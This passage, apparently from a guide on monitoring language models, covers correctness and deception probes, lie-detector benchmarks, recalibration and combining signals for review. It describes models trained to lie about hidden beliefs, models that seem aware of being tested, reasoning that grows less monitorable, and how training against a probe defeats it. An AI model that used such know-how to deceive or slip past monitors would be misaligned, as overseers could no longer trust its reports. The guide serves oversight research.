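In honest training data, $m$ is always 1, so the probe can't learn how $m$ relates to correctness, and the usual penalty on large weights sets $w_m$ to zero. If $w_k$ is 2 and $b$ is 0, the probe gives 88% for a right answer and 12% for an honest mistake. It also gives 88% for a lie, because the model represents the right answer internally.

Real activations are messier, and a probe trained on them might instead learn whether the stated answer fits the information encoded in the model, in which case it would give a lie a low score. An overseer can't tell from honest training data which of the two the probe has learned, and so has to test it on known lies.

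A model that had learned the right dose but deliberately gave a wrong one could state 95% confidence while the probe gave 88%. Both numbers would be wrong, even though the small gap between them would look reassuring. Agreement between stated and internal confidence is therefore not evidence of honesty.

### Detecting lies that training has put there

Deception probes learn from examples of honesty and lying instead of right and wrong answers. Results are encouraging when a prompt tells the model to lie. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes were no better than chance at spotting deceptive arguments in models of 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy was 70% to 80% in models above seven billion and over 90% in versions trained to reason. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models, the largest with a trillion parameters, and all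 four worked better on more capable models.

A hidden habit of lying is a harder test. Researchers study it with model organisms, which are models they train to have a known fault. Such a model is lying only if it believes the opposite of what it says, and Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of this in most of the existing model organisms they surveyed. They built 13 new ones whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies having any idea of the user's gender when asked.

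The table compares three detectors on lies that models were instructed to tell and lies that result from training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed → trained | AUROC, instructed → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
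| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

All three did much worse on lies from training, but the choice of threshold explains part of the drop for the probe on the reply itself. The researchers set each threshold so that about 1% of ordinary replies would count as lies. The probe still ranked lies above honest replies 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy at this threshold was barely better than chance. An overseer could choose a better threshold using labelled lies from the same model, but would rarely have them.

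The probe on the reply follows a method by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies with a 1% false-alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues replicated that work, they found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold, and correcting it reduced the share caught to 73.2%. They also cite Liars' Bench, a benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues that includes lies that models were instructed or trained to tell. Similar detectors performed close to chance on it in many settings.

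A fourth detector, a language model that read the suspect model's reasoning and reply, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This score is inflated because the researchers included only models and responses whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A model that lied without writing down its real belief would be harder to catch this way. These models also hadn't been trained to evade the detectors, and training a model against a frozen probe can defeat the probe.

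### What deception probes detect besides lies

A deception probe can do well in a test by detecting something that merely accompanies lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This definition can count role-played statements as lies, which suits an overseer who wants to catch falsehoods whatever their cause.

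In Llama 3.3 70B, six of the eight probes separated true from false answers with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the false answers all came from role-play prompts and the true ones from an ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same role-play prompt, two of the six scored below chance, including the "did you lie?" probe at 0.33.

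Further tests suggested that many of the probes respond to whether the model is following instructions or how probable its words are. In ordinary training data, honest answers usually also follow instructions and use probable words, so a probe can rely on those features instead of honesty. When von Klinski and colleagues separated truth from obedience to instructions, seven of the eight probes scored below chance. The eighth scored well on that test but below chance on the original role-play answers.

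The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts, including examples in which following instructions meant giving a false answer. It scored 0.98 on the role-play answers under the same prompt, and at least 0.90 on role-play answers in all three models tested. Its perfect scores on the tests of obedience and word probability are less informative, because they designed its training data to remove those weaknesses. In Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe also passed those tests almost perfectly, yet it scored only 0.17 when true and false answers shared a role-play prompt. An unidentified factor was therefore still distorting its scores.

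## Setting up a monitor that uses more than one signal

No confidence signal has held up in every test, but two signals from the same model often miss different errors. An overseer who can read both may catch more errors than with either alone, provided labelled answers show how much weight each deserves. The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the job: catching wrong answers, predicting what the model will do, or detecting a false report.
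2. List the signals that the available access allows.
3. Recalibrate each signal on labelled answers that played no part in training it.
4. Combine the signals into one score, with weights fitted to labelled answers.
5. Set a threshold from the number of answers that reviewers can check.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 after every update to the model or the prompt.

### Choosing signals by job and access

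The table gives a starting point for the first two steps. Each row adds to the options in the row above.

| What the overseer can read | Catching wrong answers | Predicting whether the model will answer or decline | Detecting a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sampling agreement and recalibrated stated confidence | Stated confidence | Another model that reads the reasoning and the reply |
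| Text and token probabilities | Token confidence, which may be enough for yes-or-no questions | Token confidence alongside stated confidence | No further signal with good evidence behind it |
| Weights, and so activations | A correctness probe, if it beats token confidence on similar questions | A probe trained on which questions the model declined | A deception probe, tested on known lies from the same model |

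When the overseer has only the model's text, sampling agreement is worth using for important answers. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, it had about twice the resolution of stated confidence at about ten times the cost, and they advise against routing answers on stated confidence alone. The overseer can also combine the two signals. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this can help where better prompting fails to remove overconfidence. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that samples several answers, each with a stated confidence, and gives more weight to those that match the majority answer.

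If the provider returns token probabilities, one request can usually supply both stated and token confidence. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, removing the question about confidence left accuracy unchanged and had little effect on the token probabilities. This may not hold for long reasoning, because Ma and colleagues' mathematics model lost some accuracy when it also had to state its confidence.

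### What providers' interfaces return

Many overseers of the strongest models will have only the text those models produce. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page warns that the supported request options vary by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message from the GPT-5 series stating that reasoning models do not support "logprobs", the logarithms of token probabilities. According to another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

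Access to token probabilities depends on the model, its settings and the interface. A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* obtained them from both models with reasoning switched off, but got an empty list when the request also required a fixed data format. A monitor is likely to need that combination because software has to read the replies. *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* includes a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 nano, an older model that does not reason before answering. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, on Google's developer forum, a 2025 reply to Jiri_Podivin confirmed that Gemini did not return token probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. Gemini's own interface may differ.

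Most of this information comes from users' reports, and interfaces change. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, so an overseer who plans to use token confidence should first send that model a test request in the monitor's exact format. Activations are even harder to get, because providers of most frontier models don't give outsiders access to them.

### Recalibrating each signal

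Platt scaling, which adjusts the logit of a confidence $c$ with two fitted numbers, is a simple way to recalibrate:

$$c'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\ell(c)+b)}},\qquad \ell(c)=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The overseer chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimize the cross-entropy loss on labelled answers, as when training a probe. Suppose this gives $a=0.4$ and $b=-0.3$. A stated confidence of 95% then becomes 71%, and 80% becomes 56%. A stated 100% has an infinite logit, so the overseer has to cap it first, perhaps at 99%. As long as $a$ is positive, the ranking of answers stays the same.

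Recalibration can change which signal looks best. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) scored six confidence signals on tasks that overseers might face, such as spotting deceptive replies and unsafe plans, both before and after Platt scaling. Three of the signals came from repeated answers: agreement, the entropy of the answers, and "computed confidence", which is apparently one minus that entropy.

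| Signal | ECE, before → after | Brier score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 → 0.072 | 0.198 → 0.184 |
| Non-linear probe | 0.125 → 0.039 | 0.202 → 0.196 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.130 → 0.037 | 0.222 → 0.197 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.629 → 0.025 | 0.663 → 0.189 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 → 0.020 | 0.235 → 0.198 |
| Computed confidence | 0.250 → 0.016 | 0.255 → 0.187 |

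Before recalibration, both probes had a much lower ECE than stated confidence, and the non-linear probe had the lowest, slightly below sampling agreement. After recalibration, both probes had a higher ECE than every other signal. The raw entropy figures are probably so poor because entropy measures doubt rather than confidence, which a negative $a$ corrects.

The linear probe had the best Brier score both times. Little calibration error remains after Platt scaling, so the remaining differences in Brier score mostly reflect how well each signal separates right answers from wrong ones. But the probe beat computed confidence by only 0.003, which is too little to conclude that either signal is better, and the researchers fitted the probes to data from an earlier round of collection.

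The low ECE figures after recalibration can also be misleading, because a correction fitted to several kinds of task at once can be wrong for each of them. Suppose a model is right on 90% of one kind of task and 50% of another, in equal numbers, and its recalibrated confidence is always 70%. Its ECE is zero over all tasks but 0.20 within each kind. Shi and colleagues found this effect in the signals they took from proprietary models. Recalibration on pooled data reduced overall ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, but ECE within single datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. An overseer should therefore measure calibration separately for each kind of task, and fit separate corrections where there are enough labels.

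Shi and colleagues also tested an option for overseers who have the weights, a small add-on to Qwen3.5-9B trained to read the question, reasoning and answer and predict whether the answer is right. It ranked answers about as well as agreement among five samples did (average AUROC 0.728 against 0.698), using a fifth of the compute. Its lead was clearer on two safety-related tasks (0.730 against 0.616). In one of them, a test of spotting sabotage, all five samples matched on 62% of the questions, so agreement gave all of those answers the same score and couldn't rank them against each other.

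### Combining two signals

A logistic combination is Platt scaling with more than one input. If $s$ is the stated confidence in an answer and $q$ the probe confidence, the combined confidence $c$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c}=b+w_s\,\ell(s)+w_q\,\ell(q)$$

The overseer fits $b$, $w_s$ and $w_q$ to labelled answers. A weight near zero means its signal adds little once the other is known. The fit also recalibrates the combined score, so the separate corrections are mainly useful for comparing the signals and as a fallback if one becomes unavailable.

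The labelled answers used to fit the combination of signals must be ones that the probe didn't train on. A probe separates correct from incorrect answers better on its training data than on new data, so a combination fitted to the training data would give the probe too much weight. Dividing the labelled answers into three sets avoids this: one to train the probe, one to fit the combination and one to test the result.

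*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to an ensemble of many scores, with weights tuned on answers graded for hallucinations. The overseer can tune the weights alone and choose a threshold later, or tune both together. Tuning both together suits a monitor with a fixed threshold, but the overseer then has to refit both if the review budget changes.

Overseers have good reason to expect some gain from combining signals, but no guarantee. Kumaran and colleagues found that combining signals improved predictions of a model's verdict on its own answer, but an overseer who wants to catch errors needs to predict whether the answer is correct. Shi and colleagues used logistic regression to combine a model's confidence with a human's, and this did no better overall than taking the answer from whichever was more confident. However, their method chose between two answers,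 which is a different task from using two signals to judge one answer.

### A worked example with 1,000 answers

A table of counts is the easiest way to see the value of a second signal. In this invented example, a model has completed 1,000 tasks and made 100 errors. The overseer has labelled every task and divided each signal into high and low.

| Stated confidence | Probe confidence | Tasks | Errors | Error rate |
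|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| High | Low | 200 | 56 | 28% |
| Low | High | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Low | Low | 60 | 26 | 43% |

Suppose reviewers can check 100 answers and recognize every error they see. Stated confidence is low on 100 answers, and checking those finds 30 errors. The probe's confidence is low on 260 answers, 82 of which are wrong, so checking a random 100 of them finds about 32 errors. With both signals, reviewers first check the 60 answers on which both are low and find 26 errors. They then check a random 40 of the 200 answers on which only the probe's confidence is low and find about 11 more, for a total of about 37.

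| Reviews | Errors found with stated confidence | Errors found with the probe | Errors found with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 32 | 37 |
| 260 | 42 | 82 | 82 |
| 300 | 46 | 83 | 86 |

The review budget determines how much each signal contributes. At 100 reviews, the signals are almost equally useful alone and clearly better together. At 260, the overseer can check every answer that has a low probe reading, so stated confidence adds nothing. Stated confidence also does poorly alone at this budget, because after the first 100 checks it doesn't help the overseer choose among the other 900 answers.

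Reviewers would find errors in 28% of the answers with high stated confidence and a low probe reading, but in only 10% of those with low stated confidence and a high probe reading. In this example, the overseer should therefore follow the probe when the two signals conflict. The drug dose, with 95% stated confidence and a probe reading of 40%, would have a 28% chance of being wrong. That is lower than the 60% implied by the probe alone, but far above the 2% for answers on which both signals are high.

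In a logistic regression fitted to these counts, with each signal coded as high or low, a low probe reading multiplies the odds of an error by about 16, and low stated confidence multiplies them by 2.3. The estimated error rates for the four rows are 2%, 27%, 5% and 47%. The 5% estimate is half the observed rate because the regression uses the same multiplier for low stated confidence whether the probe reading is high or low. The estimates still rank the rows correctly, so the overseer would check the same answers.

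If the counts were real, the error rates would be less certain than the table suggests. The 10% rate is based on only four errors, and its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 23%. Dividing the signals into high and low also loses detail. If answers with the probe's lowest readings were wrong more often than those with merely low readings, the overseer could check them first and find more than 32 errors with the probe alone.

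Overseers can use a disagreement for more than human review. When stated confidence is high but token confidence is low, Zhang and colleagues suggest flagging the answer, abstaining, choosing another candidate answer or drawing more samples. Drawing ten more samples for each of the 200 answers in the second row would require generating 2,000 extra answers, compared with 10,000 for sampling every task, and might show which of the 200 most need a reviewer.

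### From the review budget to a threshold

The overseer sorts recent answers by combined confidence and sets the threshold so that the share of answers below it matches the share reviewers can check. If reviewers can check one answer in ten, a tenth of the recent answers should fall below the threshold. If many answers tie at the threshold, the overseer should randomly choose which of them to review, because always taking the earliest ones would leave later errors unchecked.

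An overseer with a flexible budget can decide what to review by comparing costs. A review is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the cost of missing it, exceeds the cost of the review. If a missed error costs as much as 20 reviews, the break-even error rate is 5%, and every row is worth checking except the one with both signals high. If it costs as much as three reviews, the break-even rate is 33%, and only answers with both signals low are worth checking.

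Reviewers make mistakes too. Shi and colleagues had committees of three people answer the same questions as the models. Without assistance, the committees were right on 36.7% of the questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong. Committees that saw three candidate answers from the model, with reasons, were right on only 20.6% of them. We can't conclude that the assistance caused the difference, because the study may not have assigned people to the two conditions at random. If reviewers corrected 37% of the errors they received, they would correct about 14 of the 37 errors in the example. An overseer should test reviewers on answers with known errors, and could try having them form a view before they see the model's answer.

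Better routing did not make up for these limits. Choosing correctly between the unassisted committee and Sonnet on every question would have given 78.0% accuracy, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But across 260 combinations of dataset, signal, recalibration method and pairing, even the best routing rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and model answers.

### Keeping one probe in reserve

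An overseer who has the model's weights should train one extra probe and use it only for checking. Nobody should train the model against this probe, or use it to compare versions of the model or to pick the best of several answers.

Using a signal to pick answers is enough to make it unreliable, even if the model never changes. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question, each with a 60% chance of being right, and the probe's readings vary at random between 40% and 80%. If the overseer keeps the answer with the highest reading, that reading will average 76%, but the answer will still have a 60% chance of being right. A reserved probe with unrelated random errors would average 60% on the chosen answers, revealing the inflation.

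Overseers should train the reserved probe on different questions from the other probe, and preferably on a different layer. They also need to refit it when the model's activations change. Even then, both probes rely on the same model's activations, so when they disagree, overseers need a fresh set of labelled answers to determine which is more accurate.

### Monitors that translate activations into text

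Developers can get more than a single number from activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to try to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activation, but nothing directly rewards them for being readable or true. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used the method to find cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

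Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team is investing in them partly because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch less in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Technical primer* (AISI, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

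Anthropic's update focuses on unwanted behaviour, and descriptions of activations do not give the probability that an answer is right. To catch errors with these descriptions, a developer could have another model mark whether each one expresses doubt, then test the marks against labelled answers, as with any other signal. Until the marks pass that test, it would be safer to let a mark of doubt send an answer to review, but never to let the absence of one cancel a review triggered by another signal.

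### How a failing monitor shows itself

Bunched scores are the easiest failure to spot. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage. If 95% of answers share one score, the overseer can use the scores to prioritize at most the other 5% for review and has to choose among the rest at random. An overseer can check for bunching in a few minutes, without labels, by counting the distinct scores and the share of answers with the most common one. Zhang and colleagues advise against letting bunched or prompt-sensitive scores control when a model abstains. If token probabilities are available, weighting the stated digits by their probability allows finer thresholds but hardly improves the ranking.

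Counts can show drift after an update before anyone labels an answer. In the example, the probe score is low on 260 of 1,000 tasks. Chance alone would keep that count between about 233 and 287 in most batches of the same size, so a count of 350 would mean that the model, the prompt or the tasks had changed. New subjects can make a signal as unreliable as a new model can. In the forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues studied, an unfamiliar news source made stated confidence less reliable.

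The error rate behind each count may rise even if the counts stay steady. The overseer can detect this only with labels, which are most needed for the answers that the monitor would never send to a reviewer. In the example, the overseer could use 10 of every 100 reviews to check random answers from the 700 on which both signals are high. This lowers the number of errors found from about 37 to about 35. After ten batches, the overseer has checked 100 such answers and would expect two errors. An alarm triggered by five or more errors would be false about 5% of the time, and would detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6% about 72% of the time.

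Training one signal on another causes the failure most likely to look like an improvement. Xi and colleagues trained stated confidence to match a probe, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* used sampling agreement as the target. In the example, the signals originally miss errors almost independently, since both are high on 14 of the 100 errors and chance alone would give 13. If training then made the stated number copy the probe perfectly, both would be high on 740 answers, of which 18 are wrong, and low on the other 260, of which 82 are wrong.

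The signals would agree on every answer, up from 76%. But the error rate among answers accepted on both signals would rise from 2.0% to 2.4%, and 100 reviews guided by both would find 32 errors, down from 37. An overseer who sees the disagreements disappear after an update should ask the developer what the model's stated confidence was trained on, and refit the combination before relying on it.
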